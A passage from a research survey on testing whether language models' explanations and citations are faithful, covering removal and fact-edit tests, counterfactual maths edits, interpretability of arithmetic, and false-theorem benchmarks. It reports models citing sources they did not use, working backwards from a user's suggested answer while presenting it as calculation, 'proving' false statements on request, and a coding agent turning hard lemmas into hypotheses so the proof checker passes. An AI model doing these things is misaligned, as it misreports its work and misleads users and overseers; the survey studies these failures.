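If the statement's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.06, its log-probability drops by ln 10, or about 2.3. A tester can use this measure to check a model's own citations by removing the sentences it cited and comparing the drop with the one from removing the same number of top-ranked sentences. A much smaller drop for the cited sentences would suggest that the model relied on something it did not cite.

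Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply removal directly to a model's citations in long answers. For a statement r that cites the sentences E from a context C, they calculate two scores:

- necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

A set of citations scores high on necessity if the statement becomes improbable without the cited sentences, and high on sufficiency if those sentences alone keep it probable. Chuang and colleagues sampled ten sets of citations for each statement, kept the set with the highest sum of the two scores, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer such sets. Training and selection together raised the model's citation score on five sets of long-document tasks from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100.

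That score comes from GPT-4o's judgment of whether the cited text supports the statement. The gain shows that a removal test can teach a model to cite better support, but not how often a claim disappears when its source is removed. The necessity score doesn't show this either, because it concerns a sentence's exact wording, which may become much less probable without the passage even if the model still makes the same claim in other words.

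Longer answers add another difficulty, because later sentences often depend on earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence is still in the model's input when a tester scores the second, so removing the passage with the birth year may barely change the second sentence's score, even though the age comes indirectly from that passage.

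### Why a claim can survive without its source

The simplest removal test would delete the cited passage, generate new answers and check whether the claim still appears. If the claim is repeatedly missing from these answers but not from answers generated with the full context, the passage mattered. If the claim remains, another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may know it from training.

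Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this ambiguity by changing a fact instead of deleting it. They pick a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it now gives the false year, and answered from memory if it gives the original one.

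Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate generally rose with size within the Qwen 2.5 family. In the four largest models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as for other claims, even though the cited passage now contained the false year and contradicted the claim.

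Deleting a passage can be a misleading test of whether a model used it. Without any documents, Qwen 2.5 7B could produce the original value for 220 of its claims. When given the edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220, so it was still using the passages for most of these claims. If the testers had deleted the passages instead, the model could have produced the same values without them, and accurate citations would have looked unfaithful.

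Abbas and colleagues also tried ContextCite on this model's claims. It did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages, scoring 0.507 where guessing gives 0.5. It can still serve as a yardstick, because it measures how much a sentence raises the probability of a statement rather than where the statement came from.

When a fact in the passage is changed, how often a model answers from memory depends partly on how believable the edit is. Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of all its cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false value from the passage but also stated the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The edit must also change every copy of the fact. In an early version of the experiment,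 the original year remained in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

This method has produced very little data on long answers. Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 800 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long explanations. Only 132 of the answers contained a value they could change, and 89 of those gave a clear result. Four of the 89 claims (4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 11%) came from memory. Because the method needs a number to replace, it can't test the arguments and advice that make up most of a long answer.

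### Citations that move while the answer stays the same

A tester can also alter a passage other than the cited one. Wallat and colleagues copied a short phrase from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+, a model specially trained to cite sources, cited the altered passage up to 57% of the time.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a better control. In one case, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. Such additions moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth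 set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

The control matters because the model would have cited some passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model already cited for another sentence, and the model cited those passages somewhere in 79 to 90% of the new answers. Without the added words, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. The high raw rate therefore does not show what effect the added words had.

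A citation that changes this easily doesn't reliably show where the claim came from. But this doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. The model may have learned the actor's name from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

### Removing whole documents

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) regenerate an answer with one retrieved document removed at a time. In their worked example, one cited document had only a weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. Their threshold adapts to each question so that about half of the documents count as influential, which makes some mismatch with the citations almost inevitable when the model may cite only two of ten. They skipped the removals in their full run of 7,405 questions because they would have needed about eleven model runs per question.

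*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger test, in which a model reads news articles, reasons in writing and estimates the probability of an event. The researchers removed one article at a time, making 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions, and accounted for how much the reasoning normally varies between runs of the same prompt. Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). A reader who compared the reasoning with and without an article would therefore learn little about how much that article affected the forecast. However, the researchers compared the texts by their shared words and character sequences, a method that can miss a small but important change in the argument.

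Other recent tests that change the input are also limited to short outputs. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that writes reasons for flagging possible money laundering. Adding counterfactual checks raised its score for faithfulness under evidence removal from 0.57 to 0.76, but a flip in these checks is a change in the decision, not in a long answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses 100 altered medical exam questions to test whether models' explanations reflect what drove their answers. It also includes 30 free-text questions from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice, but uses them only for human ratings, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measure plausibility.

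## Mathematics with a numerical answer

A program can check a counterfactual as easily when the answer is a single number as when it is a label. But writing the edit is harder for a mathematics problem than for a film review, because the model has to find numbers that lead to the target answer.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried this with 250 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. After the model answered each problem, they picked a target 1 to 10 higher than its answer and asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be the target. In the free request, they asked only for this revision. In a second version, similar to the one Kalyvas and colleagues used, they asked for reasons first. The table gives the percentage of valid edits at temperature 0, both in a fresh conversation and with the earlier turns included.

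| Model | Free request, fresh | Free request, turns in view | Reasons first, fresh | Reasons first, turns in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 17 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Llama 70B | 13 | 61 | 10 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 52 | 2 | 51 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 86 | 74 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 21 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6 | 85 | 5 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 3 | 54 | 4 | 48 |

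A Llama model had the highest validity for the free request in a fresh conversation, at 13%, compared with 94% for film reviews. Validity was higher for every model when the earlier turns, which contain the target, stayed in the context.

When Mistral Small listed its reasons first, it scored 74% in a fresh conversation (the paper's text gives 72%) and only 1% with the earlier turns in view, the reverse of the usual pattern. At temperature 0.5, it scored 1% in a fresh conversation and 67% with the earlier turns in view. Mistral 7B shows a similar reversal, but only at temperature 0.5. The most likely explanation is that some figures are in the wrong columns, so the 74% is poor evidence that listing reasons helps.

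The test was also harsh. The prompt required the models to give only the final integer, so they could not write out their working, and none had more than about 70 billion parameters.

### Two ways to miss the target

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues illustrate the failure with a problem about a care package. Ken pours jelly beans into a box until it weighs 2 pounds, then adds enough brownies to triple the weight. He adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally enough gummy worms to double the weight. If j is the first weight and a is the later addition of jelly beans, the box ends up weighing

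2(3j + a).

With j = 2 and a = 2, the answer is 16 pounds, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama got this right. When told to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed j to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 2(9 + 2) = 22, but the model answered 26 when given that problem in a fresh conversation.

The edit does not solve the inverse problem, which is to find a version whose correct answer is 25. The model also failed to predict its own answer, since it predicted 25 and gave 26. Only the second failure makes the edit invalid. If the model had miscalculated differently and answered 25, the edit would have counted as valid even though its correct answer was not 25.

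The target of 25 was awkward because no whole-number values of j and a can give it. If both are whole, 3j + a is whole, and twice that is even. The same problem affects half of the ten targets the testers could have drawn for this problem. But 25 can be reached by setting j = 3.5, since 2(10.5 + 2) = 25, or by rewording the last step so that Ken adds 17 pounds of gummy worms to the 8 already in the box.

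Even the edit to 3.5 might have been invalid for this model, since a model that gets 26 when the correct answer is 22 may well not get 25 when the correct answer is 25. A tester can separate errors in algebra from errors in self-prediction by comparing the target with the correct answer to the edited problem, and then comparing that correct answer with the model's answer. The validity rate combines the two kinds of error, so the low figures in the table do not show how much each contributed.

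### Reversed problems with known answers

Finding the j that makes the box weigh 25 pounds is an ordinary mathematics problem with a different quantity unknown. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates such problems automatically. A program hides one number in an existing problem and adds the original answer as a known fact. A language model then rewrites the text so that the hidden number is the unknown. A second prompt checks that the new problem has a unique solution and does not reveal the hidden number. The program keeps the problem only if the solution matches that number.

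For Ken's box, the reversed problem could state that the final weight is 16 pounds and ask how heavy the box was after the first jelly beans were added. The answer must be 2, because the program hid that number. If we replace 16 with 25, the answer becomes 3.5, which is the edit the Llama model needed.

Models do well on such problems. The distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.5% of the reversed GSM8K problems, almost the same as its 96.6% on the originals. In the earlier test, the same model produced valid edits only 3% of the time. The comparison is loose, because a reversed problem always has a solution that fits the story and the models could write out their working. Still, it suggests that an inability to reason backwards was not the main obstacle to producing valid edits.

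Reversal gives testers a supply of edits whose correct answers they know without solving anything. It can lower or raise a model's score. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the same DeepSeek model fell from 56.8% to 37.5%, while Gemma 3 27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on the 2025 problems. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's overall score can stay level while the set of problems it solves changes considerably. Testing whether a model can predict its own answers therefore requires comparing results on individual problems rather than averages.

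### A correct model's counterfactuals describe the problem

Suppose a model solves every problem of this kind. The smallest edit to a problem that makes the model answer 25 is then the smallest edit that makes 25 correct. Anyone can find that edit with algebra, without using the model. Every other model that is always right has the same counterfactuals, even if it works completely differently inside.

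Current models answer nearly all standard problems correctly. Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which ranks models on competition-style problems, no longer adds new models because scores are close to the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro led it in January 2026 with 96.4%. Rewording problems makes little difference. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the original problems and 96.9% on the reworded versions.

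High validity from such a model would therefore be almost no evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose the model gets 980 of 1,000 edited problems right. Someone with an answer key and no knowledge of the model would predict all 980 of those answers. An explanation can improve on this only for the other 20, and only by identifying the particular wrong number, since a warning that the model might make a mistake does not predict an answer. If the explanation lets an observer predict 5 of the 20, accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.5% and the normalized gain is 0.005/0.020 = 0.25, a respectable score based on only five answers.

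Restricting the model to bare answers made the grade-school test more informative in this one respect. If a model often makes mistakes when it cannot write out its working, it has to account for those mistakes, which are not in any answer key, to write a valid edit.

### Edits that should make no difference

A more direct way to learn about the model is to look for edits that don't change the correct answer. If the model's answer changes anyway, the change comes from the model or from chance variation between runs, not from the mathematics.

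*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) inserts irrelevant sentences into problems. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%, and the model has to calculate his profit. The edited version adds that Josh runs 60 metres in each sprint, which leaves the answer at $70,000. The table shows how inserted sentences containing numbers affected accuracy on GSM8K.

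| Model | Original | One extra sentence | Twice as many extra sentences as original ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

A single irrelevant sentence without numbers had hardly any effect on most models. So if Qwen2.5-Math explained that a stray number in the text might have changed its answer, it would be telling us something true and useful about the model that nobody could have derived from the problem. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and did not ask for such explanations, but their edits would test them well.

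As models improve, fewer edits are informative, because fewer change the answer. Adding one stray number lowered o3's accuracy by less than two points, so a tester would have to test many easy problems to find a few changed answers. Harder problems produce more changed answers. On the 2025 AIME problems, adding the largest number of extra sentences lowered o3's accuracy from 88.7% to 80.7%.

Sun and colleagues also deleted the question itself. The models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that models may rely on memorised patterns. The question may also be easy to guess from a story about renovating a house for resale. In either case, a model that attributed its answer to the wording of the question would be wrong about many of these problems.

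In another error of this type, a model given only a reversed problem sometimes gives the answer to the original. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| equals 20. The original problem was presumably in its training data. Across all models, answers to the reversed GSM8K problems matched the original answer 1.4% of the time, and the rate was lower on some newer collections. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not inspect the training data.

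They also found that models from the same family are more likely to fail on the same reversed problems than models from different families. If the failures came only from the problems' difficulty, all families should fail on similar problems. A counterfactual that holds for the Qwen models but not for Gemma is therefore evidence about the Qwen models.

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Transformer Circuits Thread) found that the model followed a user's suggested answer when it could not do the calculation itself. One prompt asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model cannot calculate that cosine unaided, so it worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new suggestion. A second prompt required the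 square root of 0.64, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

The counterfactual "If you had suggested a different number, I would have given that one" is therefore true for the cosine and false for the square root. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the model's written working, because both read like calculations.

### Small changes that demand another method

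A user may care less about the number than about how the model reached it. The counterfactual question is then what would have made the model solve the problem differently.

In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The simple edit changes the answer, but the original method still works. The hard edit changes about as little of the text, but the problem can no longer be solved by the original method.

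In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. The three must still be neighbours, but the second presenter must also sit in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

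Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the second problem to the first and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and this confusion accounted for 30% of its mistakes. In another problem, the original task was to find all integers that satisfy an equation, and the task in the hard version was to find the smallest. OpenAI's o1-mini got the hard version right in 15 of 20 attempts and listed every solution in the other five.

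| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Part of the drop on hard edits occurs because these problems require more mathematics, not because models reuse the old method. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions. These are rough estimates for models from 2024, and the drop is probably much smaller for later models.

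These pairs are useful for testing explanations because a description of a method implies a prediction. Suppose a model explains its answer to the original table problem by saying that it counted groups of three neighbours and ignored their order. Applied unchanged to the hard version, that method gives 1/12 too. If the model answers 1/12, the explanation has correctly predicted a mistake. If it answers 1/36, we learn little, because the model may have used the method it described on the original problem and switched when the hard version required it.

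We could ask the model to predict whether an edit would make it change its method. But for a strong model, we can already tell from the annotators' labels, because any competent solver has to change methods on the hard edits and can keep the same method on the simple ones. As with the final answers, the prediction is informative about the model only where the mathematics leaves a choice.

Huang and colleagues gave another reason to run edited problems in a fresh conversation. Showing models the original problem and its solution first helped with many hard edits but misled the models on many others. For most models, the net improvement was under five points. Leaving the original problem in the conversation can therefore change a model's answer to the edited one, even when nobody has named a target.

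### An account of mental addition

Sometimes several methods give the same answer to a problem. In one such case, from the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features raised the activity of which others, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used something like a memorised addition table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, and the researchers found no sign that the model carried a 1.

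By intervening on the table-like feature, the researchers confirmed that it affects the model's output. The same feature is active when the model completes one journal citation, where the volume number ends in 6 and the journal dates from around 1960. The model predicts the year 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998.

Editing the question could not easily have exposed the false account. If 36 becomes 37, for example, both methods give 96. Even a wrong answer might not show which method was used, since 85 could come from forgetting to carry or from combining the correct last digit with an estimate that is slightly too low.

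According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating text that people wrote, but learned to add through a separate process that produced no description of the method. They traced only one sum in one small model, and they acknowledge that their tracing method captures only part of what the model does. Still, the example clearly shows that a plausible explanation can pass every test on the final answer and be wrong about the method.

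### Resampling single steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can delete a step and check whether the answer changes, without access to the model's internals. However, strong models tend to work out the missing step themselves. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which altered chains of thought on mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 was right 98% of the time whether or not steps were removed, while the accuracy of the much smaller Ministral 3B fell from 78% to 63%. So even if the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model may have used that step in the original run.

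Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replace a step and let the model continue from there. For each sentence of a solution, they cut the text just before it and have the model write 100 new continuations. They keep those in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, and compare the final answers with those from continuations that retain the old sentence:

importance(S) = D_KL( p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ).

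Matton and colleagues used the measure D_KL for concepts in a question. Here, a score of 0 means that replacing the sentence made no difference to the answers.

They applied this to a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on ten problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The sentences that mattered most set out a plan or went back on an earlier idea. Calculations mattered less, although they are the most common type of sentence. An older technique, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, had identified the calculations as important. But an earlier decision has often already determined that the model will do a particular calculation.

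One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning initially pointed to 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero is dropped. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which gave 419,430 and led it to the correct answer. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer fell over sentences 6 to 12 and jumped at sentence 13.

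The model did not work out until sentence 66 that its first idea had failed because leading zeros do not count. If a user had asked why the answer is 19, the leading zero would have been the natural thing to mention, and it is the better mathematical explanation. But it would be wrong as an account of how the model reached 19, because the answer came from the earlier decision to convert to decimal.

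This check takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 continuations from each sentence means about 14,400 continuations per solution. The check also works best on problems that the model gets right only some of the time. If a model always recovers and reaches the correct answer, the answers have the same distribution whichever sentence the tester replaces, and every sentence scores 0. Bogdan and colleagues tested 1,000 problems and chose ten that the model solved in 25 to 75% of attempts.

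Their second measure avoids this by looking at later steps instead of the final answer:

effect of S on a later step = P(step appears | S kept) − P(step appears | S replaced).

A stronger model might always answer 19 and explain that it converted to decimal because it had decided to double-check a quick estimate. The explanation would have support if, to use invented figures, the conversion appeared in 90% of continuations that keep the decision to double-check and in 20% of those that replace it, even though the answer never changes. The calculation needs only text that the model has written and a way to decide whether two differently worded sentences express the same step. Bogdan and colleagues count a step as present if a continuation contains a sentence whose embedding is similar enough. This criterion is crude for mathematics, where a single changed sign can turn a correct step into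 a wrong one.

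## Proofs and other open-ended mathematics

A basic theorem of calculus is that a continuous function f on a closed bounded interval attains a maximum. The usual proof has four steps:

1. Choose points x₁, x₂, x₃, … in the interval whose values f(xₙ) approach M, the least upper bound of all the values (or infinity, if there is no bound).
2. The interval is bounded, so some subsequence of these points converges to a limit c.
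3. The interval is closed, so c lies in it.
4. The function is continuous, so its values along the subsequence approach f(c). They also approach M, so f(c) = M, and f attains its maximum at c.

Without the word "closed", the theorem is false. On the interval (0, 1], which contains 1 but not 0, the function 1/x is continuous but grows without limit near 0, so it has no maximum. The proof fails at the step that places c in the interval. With xₙ = 1/n, the function's values are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the points converge to 0, which is outside the interval.

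If a model had written this proof and a user asked what difference the word "closed" made, the model could make three claims:

- "Without it, the theorem would be false." One counterexample, such as 1/x on (0, 1], settles this.
- "Without it, my proof would fail where it places c in the interval." A proof checker can test this if the proof is formal, meaning that it is in a language such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. Otherwise someone has to read the proof.
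- "Without it, I would have answered differently." To test this, one has to give the model the altered theorem repeatedly in fresh conversations.

Only the claim about answering differently is a counterfactual explanation of the model. A mathematician who had never used the model could make the other two claims.

Changing a hypothesis can also break a proof without making the theorem false. For example, we could replace "continuous" with "upper semicontinuous", which allows the value at a point to be higher than the values nearby but not lower. The last step of the proof no longer works as written, because upper semicontinuity alone doesn't guarantee that the values along the subsequence approach f(c). But the theorem is still true. Those values approach M, so f(c) is at least M, and it can't be greater because M is an upper bound. A model may also correctly state that the theorem needs a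 closed interval, yet write out a "proof" when given the version without the word "closed".

### Dropping hypotheses and verifying counterexamples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, automated the search for counterexamples. They start from theorems that already have Lean proofs and have the form "for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)". A program deletes H₁, which leaves the conjecture that H₂(x) alone implies C(x). To refute the conjecture, a model has to find an x for which

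H₂(x) and not C(x).

In the maximum theorem, x is an interval and a function on it. H₁ is the condition that the interval is closed, H₂ is that the interval is bounded and the function is continuous, and C is that the function attains a maximum. The interval (0, 1] with the function 1/x satisfies H₂ but not C.

In one test, a language model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and a second model writes a Lean proof that a counterexample exists. Lean checks the proof, so the test needs no judge model. But the proof may not use the proposed counterexample, and Li and colleagues found that it often didn't.

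Any counterexample must also violate H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues therefore gave the models partial credit in training for proving that H₁ fails. With this extra reward, the models solved about 49% of held-out problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% without it.

The program produced 575,039 candidate problems from 321,929 theorems, but not all of these problems have a counterexample. The program first removes hypotheses that the known proof doesn't use, but a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. A failed search for a counterexample therefore doesn't settle whether the theorem needs the hypothesis.

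Li and colleagues tested their trained models on 1,058 problems that another model had translated into Lean from textbooks of counterexamples. The table shows how many each system solved.

| System | One attempt | Nine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for counterexamples | 222 | 302 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-v2 | 127 | 224 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 158 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19 | 103 |

The best result was only 29% of the problems solved, but some of the translations contain errors and may be impossible to solve. The two trained models are also small, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, which proposes the counterexamples, often made mistakes in simple calculations.

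The same method can test single steps of a proof, and a proof with a false step cannot work as written. The trained models refuted 213 of 3,000 problems based on an automatic prover's reasoning steps at the first attempt.

A simpler way to test whether a formal proof depends on a hypothesis is to delete the hypothesis and run the checker again. This works only if the theorem is the one people meant to prove. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, dealt with difficult lemmas by adding them to the main theorem as hypotheses. The theorem had 42 hypotheses at one point, and persistent human intervention reduced them to 12. The checker, Lean, accepted the proof because the weaker theorem did follow from those assumptions. Deleting one of the extra hypotheses would have broken the proof, but only because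 the agent had assumed that lemma instead of proving it.

### Whether models notice that a theorem is false

To learn how a model would have answered an altered theorem, researchers have to give it that theorem. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) did this with 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5 mini altered each problem to make it false but plausible, and an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallist refined the results. Most of the typical alterations change the conclusion rather than drop a hypothesis. In one, the original task was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered task was to prove that it has none.

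The table shows how often four of the eleven models "proved" the false statement. The last two columns split the proof problems by whether the model had solved the original, true version.

| Model | All problems | Proof problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 38.4% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 44.0% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
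| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 67.0% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

The most informative problems are those a model had solved. Even when GPT-5 could prove the true theorem, it "proved" the false variant about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the model would have been wrong to claim "If the theorem had been false, I would have told you", however well it understood the original.

The wording of the request matters a great deal. Qwen3-4B "proved" 55.5% of a set of false statements when Petrov and colleagues asked it to, but when they asked it to prove the negations of the same statements, it tried to in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the model follows the user's instruction rather than its own belief. The experiment doesn't show what the model believed, because they report no test in which it had to disprove true statements. But it does support the counterfactual that this model would have argued the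 other side if the user had asked it to.

Telling models to check the problem before solving it reduced false proofs, by 34 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. Petrov and colleagues also made it look as if the model had written the false theorem itself earlier in the conversation. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed, but all the weaker models accepted false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points. So if a model writes an altered theorem as part of an explanation, leaving that theorem in the conversation may affect whether the model objects to it.

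Newer models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a successor test that uses statements refuted by recent research papers. One task is to prove that there is a finite nonabelian group of odd order in which two random elements commute with probability 1/17. A response gets 3 points for identifying the statement as false, 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof or has changed the statement, 1 for silently changing the statement, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted it had no complete proof would therefore score 66.7%.

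In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 77.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. On the August problems, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and wrote that it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

Those 91 responses are honest but hard to use as evidence about a counterfactual. A model that cannot prove the false statement might also have failed to prove a true version, in which case the alteration made no difference to its answer. BrokenMath includes the true versions, while BrokenArXiv measures only responses to the false ones.

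A model may also silently restore a missing condition. If it receives the maximum theorem without the word "closed", it may assume that the user meant a closed interval and write the usual proof. That proof is correct for the original theorem and may be identical to the one the model gave before the word was removed. A tester who counts only false proofs and objections would have no category for this response.

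### When two proofs count as different

With a numerical problem, the tester only has to compare two numbers, but two correct proofs of the same theorem can use different methods, or the same method in different words.

The maximum theorem has another short proof, which assumes we already know that a continuous function on a closed bounded interval is bounded. The least upper bound M of f is then finite. If f never reached M, the function 1/(M − f(x)) would be continuous, and therefore bounded by some number K. But then f(x) could never exceed M − 1/K, so M would not be the least upper bound. Without "closed", this proof fails where it uses boundedness, and it contains no point c. A claim about which step would fail is therefore meaningful only for a particular written proof.

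*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 ways of measuring the difference between proofs. One test used proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on a finite list, adds 1, and takes the smallest prime factor of the result. Goldbach's uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor. Furstenberg's uses topology. The table gives the similarity of three proofs to Euclid's on three of the measures, where 1 means identical.

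| Measure | Euclid's proof, reorganised | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the formal proof | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Results that the proof depends on | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| New prime that the proof produces | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Counting edits cannot distinguish a reorganised proof from a new argument. Comparing the results that each proof depends on gives the order most mathematicians would expect. But if we compare proofs that there are infinitely many primes by the new prime each produces from a finite list, Furstenberg's proof is the same as Euclid's. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, both produce 211, while Goldbach's produces 17. Furstenberg's proof leaves one step non-constructive, however, and with another natural way of filling it in, the two proofs no longer agree.

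Lean cannot measure how similar two proofs are, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Nikolaou decided which proofs should count as similar without collecting ratings from other mathematicians. A tester who wants to know whether an edit changed a model's proof therefore has to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice can determine the result.

*ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to map the claims in ordinary-language proofs and the dependencies between them, and then to suggest which parts of two maps correspond. The researchers tried it on two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, one based on the discriminant of a quadratic and the other on rescaling vectors to length 1. With a filter that hid low-confidence suggestions, the system matched the theorem and a shared definition and correctly left the two arguments unmatched.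 The researchers demonstrated it on only four pairs and intend its output as a starting point for human review, so it is not yet a way to compare thousands of proofs automatically.

Partial progress makes proofs even harder to compare. IMO markers give each solution 0 to 7 points. If an edit lowers a model's typical score from 7 to 5, the tester has to decide whether an almost complete proof counts as a different answer.

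### How well judge models grade proofs

If the altered theorem is false, any claimed proof of it must be wrong, so a judge model only has to recognise whether the response claims a proof. In BrokenMath, the judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 240 responses, and the BrokenArXiv judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100. But if both versions of the theorem are true, the judge has to check the mathematics for errors.

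Language models judge proofs fairly well when they can see a correct solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judge models on 200 attempts at IMO-style problems, with reference solutions provided. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass/fail decision on 85.5% of the attempts, and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5%. A judge that marked every attempt as a fail would have agreed on 71.5%. Requiring three cheap judges to agree before passing a proof made passes more trustworthy, but about one in seven passes was still wrong on the full set of 1,000 attempts.

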